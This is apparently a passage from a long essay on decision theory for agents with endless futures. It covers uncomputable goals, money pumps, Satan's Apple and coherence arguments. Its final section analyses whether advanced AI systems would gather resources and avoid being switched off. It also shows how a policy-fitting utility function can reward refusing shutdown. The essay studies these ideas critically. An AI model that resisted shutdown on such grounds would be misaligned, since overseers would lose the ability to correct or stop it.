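There are several ways around the theorem, but each has a drawback. We could rely on knowledge of the environment. If we know that p is at least 0.01, then 459 samples give a 99 per cent chance of seeing a transition. We could let the learner report a range for its chance of success, but the range may run from 0 to 1. Or we could change the goal. In their 2023 paper on computably continuous objectives, the same three researchers showed that an objective is learnable if it is continuous and a program can work out how many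 steps matter for any given tolerance. The average-reward method that Kazemi and Perez use for the lamp goal also depends on an assumption about the environment.

The theorem limits what a designer can promise, but it doesn't rule out an agent having such a goal. An expected-utility maximiser can evaluate policies using a prior and doesn't need a guarantee. If it considers the two treasure environments equally likely and gets no practice runs, it can work out that every policy has an expected utility of exactly ½, even without knowing p.

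Requiring success only in the long run doesn't help much either. An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between the value of its policy and the best value still attainable shrinks to zero. Leike observes that in environments with inescapable traps, an agent either gets caught in a trap or fails to be asymptotically optimal. To meet this standard, it has to investigate every suspected trap, because one of them might hide a treasure. Once caught, it counts as optimal because all its actions are equally bad.

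### Utility for events

Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, for which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem, doesn't start from complete histories at all. It assigns probabilities and utilities to events, such as "the button gets pressed" or "it rains tomorrow". The main requirement is that the utility of an event is an average over the ways it could happen. If A and B can't both occur, and at least one of them has positive probability, then

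U(A or B) = [P(A)U(A) + P(B)U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

An agent doesn't need a utility for an event of probability zero. If it tosses a coin forever, each single history has probability zero, so none of them needs a utility. Bolker's axioms go further by requiring that every event divide into smaller ones, which leaves no complete worlds for a utility function to apply to.

Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, uses this theory to argue against a view he calls reductive utility. On this view, a rational agent has beliefs about complete physical configurations of the universe and a computable function that assigns each configuration a utility. Demski argues that requiring computability rules out too many utility functions. To calculate a utility to within 0.01, a program reads finitely many facts about the world and stops, so the facts it hasn't read can't change the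 utility by more than 0.02. Every computable utility function is therefore continuous. The button goal is discontinuous, so no program can compute its utility for every history. A program that searches a history for a press never finishes if there isn't one.

An agent can still have computable utilities for the events it needs to consider. Suppose it gives probability ½ to never pressing the button, ¼ to first pressing it at step 1, ⅛ to first pressing it at step 2, and so on. A history has utility 1 if it contains a press and 0 if it doesn't. The agent's expected utility is ½ at the start and 1/(2ⁿ + 1) after n steps without a press, which gives ⅓ after one step and ⅕ after two. These numbers satisfy the averaging rule. For example, the initial ½ equals ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓. The agent never has to determine whether a complete history contains a press. It also knows that pressing now has utility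 1, so it presses immediately.

Jeffrey's theory also doesn't require preferences between arbitrary lotteries, the hypothetical choices Pitis objected to. But it treats an agent's own actions as events, so the agent needs probabilities for them. The agent evaluates an action by how good things are likely to be given that it takes the action, which is the rule of evidential decision theory. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, writes that Bolker's theorem can provide a foundation for evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they bring about, had lacked an adequate theorem of its own.

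A utility function on events can determine one on histories. Suppose that the events are sets of infinite histories, that probabilities are countably additive, and that the averaging rule extends to countably many events. The Radon–Nikodym theorem then provides a utility function on histories whose conditional expectations are the utilities of the events. This function is unique except on a set of histories with probability zero. So we can attribute utilities for completed futures to such an agent, but the agent doesn't have to calculate or use them.

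For the lamp goal, no way of assigning utilities to finite openings converges to the right answer in every history. But if an agent updates its probability that the lamp will light infinitely often, that probability converges to the correct value, 1 or 0, in all histories except a set to which the agent gives probability zero.

A review published with Demski's post questions whether events make uncomputable goals manageable. For example, a program could be chosen by tossing coins, with the button pressed at step n if the program halts after exactly n steps. We can compute the probability of any finite opening by running programs for as many steps as it contains. But the probability that the button is ever pressed is the probability that a random program halts, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. The objection is correct, but a program can approximate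 this number from below by running more and more programs. The agent is therefore no worse off than Wyeth and Hutter's worst-case agent, whose values can also be approximated only from below.

The reviewer also asks whether we need uncomputable utility functions at all, and would rather understand the computable case first. The reviewer thinks Jeffrey's theory offers only a hint about how to describe goals in terms of tables or people instead of quarks. A full answer would have to specify the language of the events and how the agent revises the events' utilities. In a later comment, Demski says he set up a false dichotomy for illustration, and that attaching utility to events and allowing utility to be uncomputable are separate proposals.

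Demski's preferred version replaces Jeffrey's axioms with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved or refuted them. The agent may revise its expectations in any way that a bookmaker with limited computing power can't exploit indefinitely. Demski admits that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent could have coherent beliefs at every step and never achieve its goal, because it could put off pressing the button forever while still believing that it will press it.

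### Choices between partial histories

Researchers who train AI systems on human preferences often show people two short recordings of behaviour and ask which is better. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) ask what such choices reveal about preferences between endless futures.

In their example, a person wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly, and each step costs 1. Recording A shows one step to the left, and recording B shows two steps towards the treasure by another route. If we count only the costs so far, A is better, since it totals −1 and B totals −2. But the person's choice depends on what they believe will happen next. Someone who thinks the left side is a dead end will prefer B, while someone who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot will reappear on the right near the treasure, will prefer A.

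Marklund and Van Roy therefore score a recording by its rewards so far plus an estimate V of the future from its final state. They assume that the person ranks lotteries over infinite histories by some reward function r, using the limit of discounting, and prefers one recording to another exactly when they would prefer the lottery that starts with it and continues as they imagine. They prove that some r and V then represent the choices between recordings, and that any r that does so also correctly ranks lotteries over infinite histories. This holds even if the person's beliefs about the environment are wrong, because the errors end up in V. If each action were instead scored by how it compares with the best one available, the false belief that the grid wraps around would look like a desire to go left.

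The theorem works for recordings of different lengths because r measures rewards relative to the average the person expects. Suppose a working step earns 1, a resting step earns 0, and the person expects the robot to work half the time after the recording ends. After n steps, a recording with three steps of work leads to a total of 3 + ½(n − 3), and one with five steps of work and five of rest leads to 5 + ½(n − 10). The shorter recording is ahead by 1.5, although it contains less work. Subtracting ½ from every reward gives the same difference from the recordings alone, with 1.5 for the shorter one and 0 for the longer. The subtraction doesn't affect the ranking of infinite histories, since they all have the same number of steps.

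So finite comparisons can be enough to determine preferences between endless futures, but only if those preferences already have a simple form. The person must also imagine that the long-run share of time in each state doesn't depend on where a recording ends. This condition fails if one recording ends with the robot locked in the kitchen for good and another with it locked in the garden. No such r can represent the lamp goal either, because that goal is indifferent between lighting the lamp at every step and lighting it only at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. If a lit step earns more than a dark one, lighting the lamp at every step is better, and if the two earn the same, leaving it dark forever is just as good.

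## Can an agent choose well at every step and still lose?

The button described earlier gives the agent 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t. Waiting one more step never lowers the best value within the agent's reach, but an agent that always waits gets 0.

### Keeping value and collecting it

Let V(h) be the attainable value after an opening h, meaning the least upper bound of the expected utilities that the agent could still achieve from there. V can't rise on average from one step to the next, because it already allows for the best continuations. If utility is bounded, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best value is therefore the sum of two losses:

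- value given up, which is the sum of the expected drops in V over all steps;
- value never collected, which is the limit of the expected V minus the policy's expected utility.

Neither loss can be negative, so a policy is best exactly when both are zero. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved a result of this kind for gambling problems in the 1960s. The two conditions correspond to Kertz and Nachman's "thrifty" and "equalizing" plans.

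An agent that presses at step 100 collects 0.99 and gives up 0.01, because V falls from 1 to 0.99 when it presses. An agent that tosses a coin at every step and presses on the first heads gives up 0.69 on average. An agent that always waits collects none of the value of 1.

Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe a case with a worse outcome. God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Whenever the man is about to leave Hell, God offers the same deal again, and the days in Heaven accumulate. Suppose a day in Heaven is worth 1, a day in Hell −1 and a day in Purgatory 0. Leaving after n days in Hell is worth n in total, so each deal looks like an improvement. He accepts every one and spends eternity in Hell. If he discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 a day, he leaves after 20 days, because two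 more days in Heaven no longer make up for another day in Hell and the delay to the 40 days he has already earned.

### Changing one action at a time

If utility is continuous, we can test whether a policy is best by changing its action at a single step and keeping the rest of the policy the same. The policy is best if no such change helps, whatever came before that step.

To see why, suppose no single change to a policy π helps, but some other policy ρ beats it. Since late differences hardly matter, following ρ for n steps and then returning to π must still beat π if n is large enough. The last step taken from ρ in this mixed plan is a single change to π, so we can replace it with π's action without losing anything. We can then do the same for each earlier step in turn, working backward to the first. The mixed plan is therefore no better than π, which is a contradiction.

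Without continuity, a terrible policy can pass the test. Suppose the goal is to light a lamp infinitely often. The policy of never lighting it passes, because lighting it once and then returning to the policy still doesn't meet the goal. The table shows when each of two tests guarantees that a policy is best.

| Goal | Never giving up attainable value | No helpful change at any single step |
|---|---|---|
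| Discounted wages | Enough | Enough |
| Never do X | Enough | Not enough |
| Press the button at least once | Not enough | Enough |
| Light the lamp infinitely often | Not enough | Not enough |

If the goal is never to do X, an agent that does X at every step still passes the single-step test, because skipping X once makes no difference when the agent does it at every other step. If the goal is to press a button at least once, an agent that never presses it gives up no attainable value at any step, because it can still press later. But this agent fails the single-step test, because one press would achieve the goal.

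Each test needs a different half of continuity. The first test works if late changes can't help much (upper semicontinuity, the condition that also guaranteed a best policy), because the attainable value must then approach the utility of the actual history. The single-step test works if late changes can't hurt much, because the agent can then return from ρ to π at a late step without losing much.

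When the button pays 1 − 1/t, every policy fails the single-step test. Let wₜ be a policy's expected utility from step t on if the button hasn't been pressed yet. For the policy to pass, wₜ would have to be at least 1 − 1/t, the value of pressing now, and at least wₜ₊₁, the value of waiting one step, at every t. Then w₁ would be at least 1 − 1/t for every t, and therefore at least 1, which no policy achieves.

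Arntzenius and colleagues describe a man, Fred, whose problem has the same form as the lamp goal. He must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions, and he wins a prize if he says "1" infinitely often. He is sure that his current answer won't influence later ones, so he is indifferent each time. He always says "0" and loses. They think Fred is irrational only if he could have formed an intention at the start that would have made him likelier to win. In their view, a series of choices can't be irrational if each choice is rational.

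### Trusting a successor

In the procrastination paradox, a different agent acts at each step. Every agent wants someone to press a button, no matter when, but leaves the task to its successors if it is sure that one of them will do it. The first agent reasons that its successor will either press the button or be sure that a later agent will. Either way the button gets pressed, so the first agent waits. Every other agent reasons in the same way, and nobody presses the button. The paradox requires an endless sequence of agents, because a last agent would have to press the button and the others could rely on it.

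In Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2013 note on the paradox, agent n waits if a theory Tₙ proves that a later agent will press, and presses otherwise. Each theory also proves that the next one is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true. Tₙ can therefore prove that agent n+1 either presses or has a proof that a later agent will. Since Tₙ also proves that any such proof is correct, it proves that some agent after n presses. This holds for every n, so every agent waits, and every theory has proved something false.

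It follows that no endless series of sound theories can each prove the soundness of the next. The theories may still be consistent, since "a later agent will press" is compatible with any finite number of agents waiting. This result limits how far a reasoner can trust successors that reason as it does, regardless of their goals. One way to avoid the problem is to let each agent trust only successors that use weaker theories, arranged so that every chain of trust ends and the last agent in it has to press.

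The decision problem remains if the agents use probabilities instead of proofs. Let bₙ be the forecast probability that agent n or a later agent presses, and suppose agent n must press if bₙ₊₁ is below 1. If bₙ were below 1, bₙ₊₁ would be too, so agent n would press and bₙ would be 1, a contradiction. Every forecast must therefore be 1. But then no agent has to press, and it is consistent for all of them to wait.

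Such forecasts can come from a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. Each forecast is consistent with the next, but all of them are wrong. They assign probability one to a press happening at some time, but probability zero to it happening at any particular time, which countable additivity would rule out.

Correct forecasts don't solve the problem either. Suppose each agent correctly predicts what the others would do, and presses exactly when no later agent would. If some agent would press, say agent 5, then no later agent would. But then no agent after agent 6 would press, so agent 6 would, which is a contradiction. If no agent would press, then every agent would, which is also a contradiction. So the agents' predictions can't all be correct.

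Continuous utility solves this problem. Suppose that each step of delay multiplies the value of a press by 0.9, and that everyone waits. Each agent's forecast of the value must then be 0.9 times its successor's. If the first forecast were 0.5, the eighth would be about 1.05, which is more than a press can be worth. The only consistent forecast is 0, and pressing immediately is better than that. But continuity also implies that a civilisation that flourishes for long enough and then dies out is almost as good as one that flourishes forever, which many people would reject.

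### Satan's Apple

Arntzenius and colleagues also describe a case in which an agent has a positive reason to make each choice, even though the choices together ruin it. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve. She may keep whatever she takes, but if she takes infinitely many pieces, God expels her from the Garden of Eden.

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) values the pieces at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and expulsion at −10. Satan offers the first piece after a minute and the second 30 seconds later, and he keeps halving the interval between offers. Whatever Eve does about the other pieces, taking the first adds ½. Taking it doesn't get her expelled if she takes only finitely many others, and refusing it doesn't save her if she takes infinitely many others. Every later piece likewise adds its own value without affecting whether she is expelled. But taking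 them all gives her 1 − 10 = −9, while refusing them all gives her 0.

Suppose instead that Eve is offered one piece at each step of an endless process. Her utility is a discounted sum of the values of the pieces she takes, minus a penalty of 10 if she takes infinitely many, which is a tail event. Taking every piece passes the single-step test, because refusing any one of them would lose its value without avoiding the penalty. Taking only the first n pieces is worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which rises towards 1 as n grows, but taking all of them is worth −9.

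Arntzenius and colleagues say that Satan's argument is invalid if Eve chooses all her pieces at once. They compare her choice with choosing an outfit. If your green trousers go better than your other trousers with any shoes and shirt, and there are finitely many outfits, then some outfit is best and it must include the green trousers. Eve has infinitely many options and none is best, so it doesn't follow that she should take every piece just because each one improves any selection. She should take some large finite number.

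If she chooses one piece at a time, the answer depends on whether her choices affect each other. If she can bind herself, meaning irrevocably commit to a plan, she can commit to taking the first million pieces and no more. If she believes that taking the first piece would make her take all the others, and that refusing it would make her refuse them, she should refuse it. But if she can't bind herself and is sure that her present choice has no influence on later ones, Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is rationally required to take every piece. They compare her to an endless line of advisers in separate cubicles, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. Adviser 37 can't affect what the others do, so his best advice is to take piece 37.

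Binding also has to be extremely reliable. If Eve has even a one-in-ten-million chance of lapsing at each step, independently of the other steps, she will take infinitely many pieces with probability 1. If her chance of lapsing at step t instead falls as 1/t², she will almost certainly lapse only finitely often, by the calculation we used for the lamp in the second section.

Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that Eve loses because she can't bind herself, and that this isn't a failure of rationality. Meacham rejects this defence. He argues that the case where she can bind herself is a different decision problem, and that doing well there doesn't excuse a theory's bad advice in the original. The defence would be more convincing if every decision rule led agents who can't bind themselves to disaster, but some don't. One alternative, which he calls cohesive decision theory, tells an agent to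 follow the best overall strategy, judged by the agent's initial beliefs and utilities.

Since Eve has no best strategy, Meacham lets her choose any strategy close enough to the least upper bound. This permits her to stop but doesn't require it. At every step, some near-best strategy has her take the current piece and stop later, so she can still take every piece by switching strategies each time. To avoid this, she has to pick one near-best strategy and keep to it, even when taking one more piece would be better.

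### McGee's bets

Satan's Apple involves only bounded utilities, but *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), by Vann McGee, presents a series of bets that guarantees a loss only for an agent with unbounded utility. In Arntzenius and colleagues' version, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. The agent values money linearly, and each bet is void except in the two cases shown.

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
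|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 if tails never comes | $3 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $1.50 |
| 2 | $4 if tails first comes on toss 1 | $9 if on toss 2 | $0.25 |
| 3 | $10 if on toss 2 | $21 if on toss 3 | $0.125 |
| 4 | $22 if on toss 3 | $45 if on toss 4 | $0.0625 |

The later bets follow the same pattern. Every bet has a positive expected gain, and these expected gains add up to $2, but an agent that accepts all the bets is certain to lose $1. For example, if the first tails comes on toss 3, the agent wins $21 on the third bet and loses $22 on the fourth. Accepting only the first n bets has an expected gain of 2 − 1/2ⁿ dollars, so accepting one more is always better.

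McGee took this as an argument for bounded utility. A commenter on *Trust in Bayes*, a post about his argument, explains that the expectation of an infinite sum can differ from the sum of the expectations only if utility is unbounded. A bound does protect the agent here. With probability 1, its total settles at −$1 after finitely many bets, so if its utility is bounded, the expected utility of accepting the first n bets approaches the utility of losing $1 as n grows. The agent will therefore refuse some bet. For example, if winnings above $1,000 add nothing to its utility, it accepts eight bets and refuses the ninth.

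A bound doesn't help Eve, because her utility itself jumps in the limit, with no chance involved. In McGee's case, the total approaches a limit for each possible result of the tosses, but the expected total doesn't approach the expected value of that limit. Continuous utility rules out both problems.

### Money pumps without a last trade

Coherence arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the axioms will do worse by their own standards. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky imagines preferring onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. He would pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, ending up with the same kind of slice and one penny less. He uses arguments like this to explain why we might describe a powerful AI system in terms of expected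 utility.

The argument has four premises:

1. The agent finds each trade acceptable.
2. The trades leave it with something worse than it could have kept.
3. It would make them even if it knew the whole series in advance.
4. Losing in this way shows that its preferences are irrational.

The pizza example doesn't satisfy the third premise, as Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. It holds A, and an exploiter will offer it C for A, then B for C, then A minus a fee for B. Looking ahead, the agent sees that it would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave it with A minus the fee. The agent would rather keep C, so it makes only the first trade and loses nothing.

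Gustafsson then describes a pump that works despite foresight. The exploiter first offers to let the agent keep A for a fee. If the agent refuses, the exploiter offers B, and if the agent refuses again, C. If the agent refuses all three offers, it keeps A for free. It would accept the last offer because it prefers C to A. Refusing the second offer would therefore leave it with C, and it prefers B to C, so it would accept B. Refusing the first offer would leave it with B, and it prefers A to B even after the fee, so it pays. Accepting any offer ends the series, so the argument doesn't have to assume that the agent would still trust its own rationality after making a mistake. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, object to that assumption in earlier arguments.

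This reasoning starts from the last offer, so it doesn't work for a series without one. We can't always fix this by cutting the series short and then moving the cut-off later and later. In the procrastination example with n agents, only the last one presses. As n grows, the prediction for each agent becomes "wait", which is wrong if they all wait, because then no one presses.

However, an agent that runs forever can still meet an exploiter who makes only three offers. Gustafsson assumes that preferences are irrational in every situation if they would force an agent into irrationality in one possible situation, however unlikely. If we accept this, finite money pumps still count against the preferences of an agent with an endless future.

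But finite pumps don't support all the axioms that an expected utility over infinite histories needs. Gustafsson's argument covers only lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes. For endless coin-tossing we also needed an axiom such as dominance, which the agent with the "diffuse bonus" violates. It values tossing a coin forever at 1 and every single history at 0. We can't exploit it by charging it for the right to toss forever and then waiting for the result, which it would value no more than a history it could have had for free. After any finite number of tosses, it still has endless tosses ahead of it, still worth 1, so it never reaches a point where it would give up what it paid for. Lin's St Petersburg ticket was different because she learned the result after finitely many tosses.

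### Does losing show irrationality?

Agents whose preferences satisfy all the axioms can also lose when the series of choices is endless. Suppose the pieces of apple are payments of 50 cents, 25 cents and so on, and the penalty for taking infinitely many is $10. If Eve can't influence her later choices, she takes every payment and ends up $9 poorer than if she had walked away. Looking ahead doesn't help, because taking the current payment is better whatever choices she predicts she will make later.

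Arntzenius and colleagues therefore hold that arguments from sure losses have no force in infinite cases. Such arguments assume that an agent that finds every bet in a package favourable is committed to finding the whole package favourable. We can justify this for finitely many bets by adding them one at a time, but in an infinite package every finite part can be favourable while the whole is not. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) describes the general pattern as a sequence of choices that converges to a "limit choice" whose utility is much lower than the value the utilities in the sequence approach. It concludes that these cases count against money-pump arguments if neither binding nor a better account of deliberation solves them.

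Gustafsson disagrees, maintaining that agents who conform to expected utility theory avoid exploitation even in an endless series of choices if they use foresight. He distinguishes exploitation, which means paying for something one could have kept for free, from merely making a worse series of choices than one could have. He accepts that clearly rational preferences can lead to a worse series of choices when the series is endless.

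Whether foresight is enough depends on a principle that Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability: what it is rational to choose now depends only on what the agent can still reach. He uses it to reject the reply that an agent with cyclic preferences could avoid a money pump by keeping to a plan. But the principle also means that Eve can't rely on her plan to stop after a million payments. Once she has taken them, the choices ahead of her are like those she started with, only smaller, and taking one more payment is still better than stopping. If her plan can justify stopping anyway, then agents that violate the axioms may be able to protect themselves by planning too. Otherwise, a loss in an endless series doesn't distinguish agents that violate the axioms from agents that satisfy them.

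I think defenders of coherence arguments should rely only on finite series of trades. In such a series, an expected-utility maximiser that works back from the last choice carries out a best plan, so it never pays for something it could have kept for free. But the arguments then support only axioms that a finite series of trades can test.

### Incomplete preferences

Even with finitely many trades, the argument for completeness is weaker than the argument against cycles. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B but isn't indifferent either, because making A slightly worse wouldn't lead it to prefer B. In Gustafsson's example, the agent can keep A or move on to a choice between B and A minus a fee. It doesn't prefer A to B, so moving on seems permissible. At the second choice, it has no preference between B and A minus the fee, so it may choose the latter, paying for what it could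 have kept for free. But it doesn't have to, as Gustafsson acknowledges, and a would-be exploiter may end up swapping B for A without collecting the fee.

Critics of coherence arguments add that an agent can avoid the loss with a simple policy of never choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A then takes B. The policy never requires it to act against a preference, because it only restricts choices between options that the agent doesn't rank. So an agent with incomplete preferences can still avoid ending up with less than it could have kept. The VNM theorem doesn't show otherwise, because it is about which preferences a utility function can represent, not about losses.

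Gustafsson again appeals to Decision-Tree Separability. By the second choice, the agent can no longer get A, and A minus the fee is no worse than anything it can still get, so he sees no reason to rule out A minus the fee. This is a serious objection to a claim about what rationality requires, but a much weaker one to a prediction about how an advanced artificial agent will behave, because a designer or a training process could produce an agent that remembers what it turned down.

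But the policy doesn't solve the endless cases. Each time Eve takes a payment, she moves to a larger holding than any she has turned down, so she never violates the policy. Only the endless series as a whole leaves her with less than she started with.

### What the trades are supposed to change

Schwarz (2022), in *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, raises a problem for the second premise, that the trades leave the agent worse off. A money pump works only if the same outcome occurs at several points in a series of choices. But outcomes must include everything the agent cares about, which may include how the agent got there. Someone who cares about keeping promises may not value A the same way after giving it up and buying it back.

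This problem is especially pressing when outcomes are whole histories, because two different series of trades never produce the same history. An exploiter can return the agent's slice of pizza, but the agent will still have traded it away. The pump therefore works only if the agent doesn't care about that difference. Gustafsson responds by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them, and he argues that rationality requires an agent not to care whether it could have had A for free. This claim about what an agent may value goes beyond the four axioms.

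Schwarz suggests another way to rescue the argument, starting with an agent that cares only about how much money it ends up with. For this agent, the same outcome can occur at different points, and an avoidable loss of money is clearly a failure. If the agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses, then any general decision rule must agree with expected utility theory in this case. Maximising expected utility is plausibly the simplest rule that does. Schwarz presents this only as an outline.

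An agent with an endless future has no final amount of money, so we have to say how it compares endless streams. If it discounts, every penny it loses lowers its utility, so a finite money pump harms it. If it cares only about its long-run average wage, no finite number of one-off fees matters to it. To harm this agent with a finite number of trades, an exploiter would need a trade with permanent consequences, such as a contract that takes a penny from every future wage.

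## Does maximising utility over whole histories constrain what an advanced agent does?

Some researchers use coherence arguments to predict that very capable AI systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. Many of them also expect a maximiser to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both help with almost any goal. But a utility function on infinite histories can fit any behaviour, so the second prediction doesn't follow from the first without further assumptions.

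### The argument from optimisation

Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* sets out the first prediction. (Arbital was the explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.) The argument starts with an example of plainly wasteful behaviour, in which an agent pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, another $50 to go on to San Jose, and another $50 to return to Berkeley. The agent has spent $150 to end up where it began.

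Choices like the ones Allais described can also waste money. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefers a 9 per cent chance of $5 million to a 10 per cent chance of $1 million. Two ten-sided dice will give a number from 00 to 99. The agent starts with a gamble that pays $1 million on 90 or above, and pays a penny to switch to one that pays $5 million on 91 or above. If the first die shows anything but 9, both gambles pay nothing. If it shows 9, the first gamble is now a sure $1 million and the second a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, so the agent pays another penny to switch back. Whatever the dice show, the agent ends up at least a penny worse off than if it had never switched.

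Arbital argues that strong and general optimisation will remove such incoherent behaviour, even if nobody objects to it as irrational. A programmer may notice the taxi bills, a learning algorithm may reinforce cheaper behaviour, or the agent may change its own habits to save money. Some incoherence will remain, because perfect coherence takes too much computation. But if humans can predict a wasteful mistake, a much more capable agent can find it and has good reason to remove it. We therefore shouldn't expect to name a specific mistake that an advanced agent will make.

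Arbital lists several loopholes in the argument. An optimisation process might fail to remove some kind of incoherence, or the incoherence might do the agent no harm. Developers might also build a powerful system by running known algorithms on a lot of hardware, while preventing the system from modifying itself. Arbital advises against relying on an advanced agent's coherence for safety unless there are other safeguards.

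### Any policy maximises something

Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a superintelligent agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but argues that this does not constrain its behaviour. For any deterministic policy, we can define a utility function that gives the agent 1 at each step if it takes the action the policy prescribes after the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this utility because it scores 1 at every step, the highest possible score. Shah's examples include a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with the letter A. Neither seems to have a goal, and there is no particular way to exploit either of them.

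Some well-known arguments about dangerous AI therefore require assumptions beyond expected utility. Steve Omohundro begins his argument that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification by assuming that they have goals in the ordinary sense. Another worry is that a slightly wrong utility function could lead to catastrophe. Shah points out that if utility is 1 for some histories and 0 for others, one mistake might be to assign a 1 to a history in which he needlessly stubs his toe, which wouldn't be catastrophic. He agrees that people are likely to build AI systems with goals, but he objects to inferring goals from intelligence alone.

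The VNM theorem doesn't rule out the twitching robot, because its axioms apply to a ranking of all lotteries, while a policy shows only which option the agent takes. As with the money pumps, the robot's choices within a single run can't conflict, because it never chooses between the same two histories twice.

### The construction on an endless horizon

Adding up one point for each step that conforms to the original policy doesn't work if the process never ends. The policy's total is infinite, so it can't serve as a real-valued utility. Comparing totals wouldn't favour the original policy anyway, because a policy that deviates once, or conforms only at every thousandth step, also has an infinite total. Long-run averages can also fail to favour it, since its average is 1 and so is the average of a policy that deviates at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. The overtaking criterion does favour the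 original policy, because each deviation gives it a lead that it never loses, but this criterion isn't an expected utility.

We can repair the construction by discounting the points. With a factor of 0.9, the policy scores 10, and a single deviation at step 2 lowers the score to 9.1. Alternatively, we can give an infinite history utility 1 if every action in it conforms to the policy, and 0 otherwise. The policy then gets 1 for certain in every environment, and any policy with a positive probability of deviating gets less.

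Both repaired utilities satisfy the four VNM axioms and dominance. These axioms therefore rule out no deterministic policy, even in an endless process. An agent that waits forever at the button that yields 1 − 1/t gets the worst possible result from the button, but it maximises a utility function that rewards waiting.

The axioms that lead to Markov rewards are more restrictive. Suppose an agent alternates between actions a and b in an environment that always returns the same observation. If its reward depends only on the latest step and its discount factor is constant, alternating is best only if a and b earn the same reward. If these are the only actions, every policy is then equally good. However, a Markov reward can favour alternation if the observations include a step counter.

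The construction needs another change if the agent can end the process. Suppose a policy switches the agent off at step 1, but would have it work for nine more steps if it were still running. The policy scores 1, while an agent that refuses to switch off and then follows the policy for nine steps scores 9. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that refuses and then works forever also scores 9. So the utility function that was supposed to fit the policy gives staying on a higher score than switching off. We can fix this by giving no points after the first deviation, so that an agent that refuses to switch off scores 0.

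### Policies that randomise

Shah also describes a policy whose action after each history was generated at random. Once all the actions are generated, the policy is deterministic, so the construction covers it. But nobody could store such a policy over many steps, because with two possible observations at each step, a table for 100 steps needs about 10³⁰ entries.

A policy that tosses coins as it goes along amounts to a random choice between deterministic policies, so it can only tie for best, and only if the policies it might choose are, with probability 1, equally good.

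If the process never ends, we can reduce the number of ties between policies. Suppose that at each step an agent takes action a with probability 0.9 and b otherwise, in an environment that always returns the same observation. Let a history have utility 1 if the long-run share of a's is 0.9, and 0 otherwise. This agent gets utility 1 with probability 1, while an agent that always takes a gets 0. But a deterministic agent that repeats nine a's and one b also gets 1. We could instead give utility 1 only to histories whose actions pass every computable test of whether they were drawn independently with these probabilities. Every deterministic policy that a program can follow would then get 0, although some that no program can follow would still get 1.

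### States or histories

We could avoid this problem by requiring utility to depend on momentary states of the world. An agent that pays to go from Berkeley to San Francisco, then to San Jose, then back to Berkeley would then have circular preferences, however much it enjoyed the trip.

But restricting preferences to momentary states also rules out reasonable goals. Suppose a novelist wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. Her goal concerns a history, and no momentary state is guaranteed to show whether she has succeeded, because people may lose or falsify the records of earlier readers. If we add a reliable record of the past to the state, preferences over states can express her goal, but they can also express the goal of making that exact taxi trip. We therefore have to choose between excluding some goals that people have and allowing preferences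 over histories, which exclude no behaviour.

Even preferences over states exclude less behaviour than they seem to. An agent that is indifferent between all states can do anything. An agent also never returns to exactly the same state, because after a round trip by taxi it is older and remembers the trip. We usually ignore such differences, as in the example in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this traveller, who may have wanted to visit Paris. We can't tell whether a round trip is wasteful without knowing what the traveller wanted from it.

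Observers also have to guess an agent's beliefs. If someone buys an umbrella every day in a desert, we can attribute either a strange desire for umbrellas or a strange belief about the weather. To call the behaviour incoherent, we have to limit which beliefs we will attribute to the agent, and the VNM axioms don't provide those limits.

### When there is no final state

Coherence constrains an agent's behaviour if the agent cares only about the final state. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* considers such an agent in a deterministic process that ends at a fixed time. Suppose the agent can reach either Berkeley or San Jose on its last step, whether it starts from Oakland or Fremont. If it would go to Berkeley from Oakland but to San Jose from Fremont, its choices are consistent only if it values the two final states equally. A utility function over whole histories could justify both choices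 without this condition, because it can also depend on the route.

*Coherence of caches and agents* makes the related point that we can infer something about an agent's current behaviour from coherence only if its utility concerns things far in the future. But an endless process has no final state, so we can't keep postponing the date that matters until we reach one. A tail goal, for example, is compatible with any finite stretch of behaviour whose effects the agent can undo.

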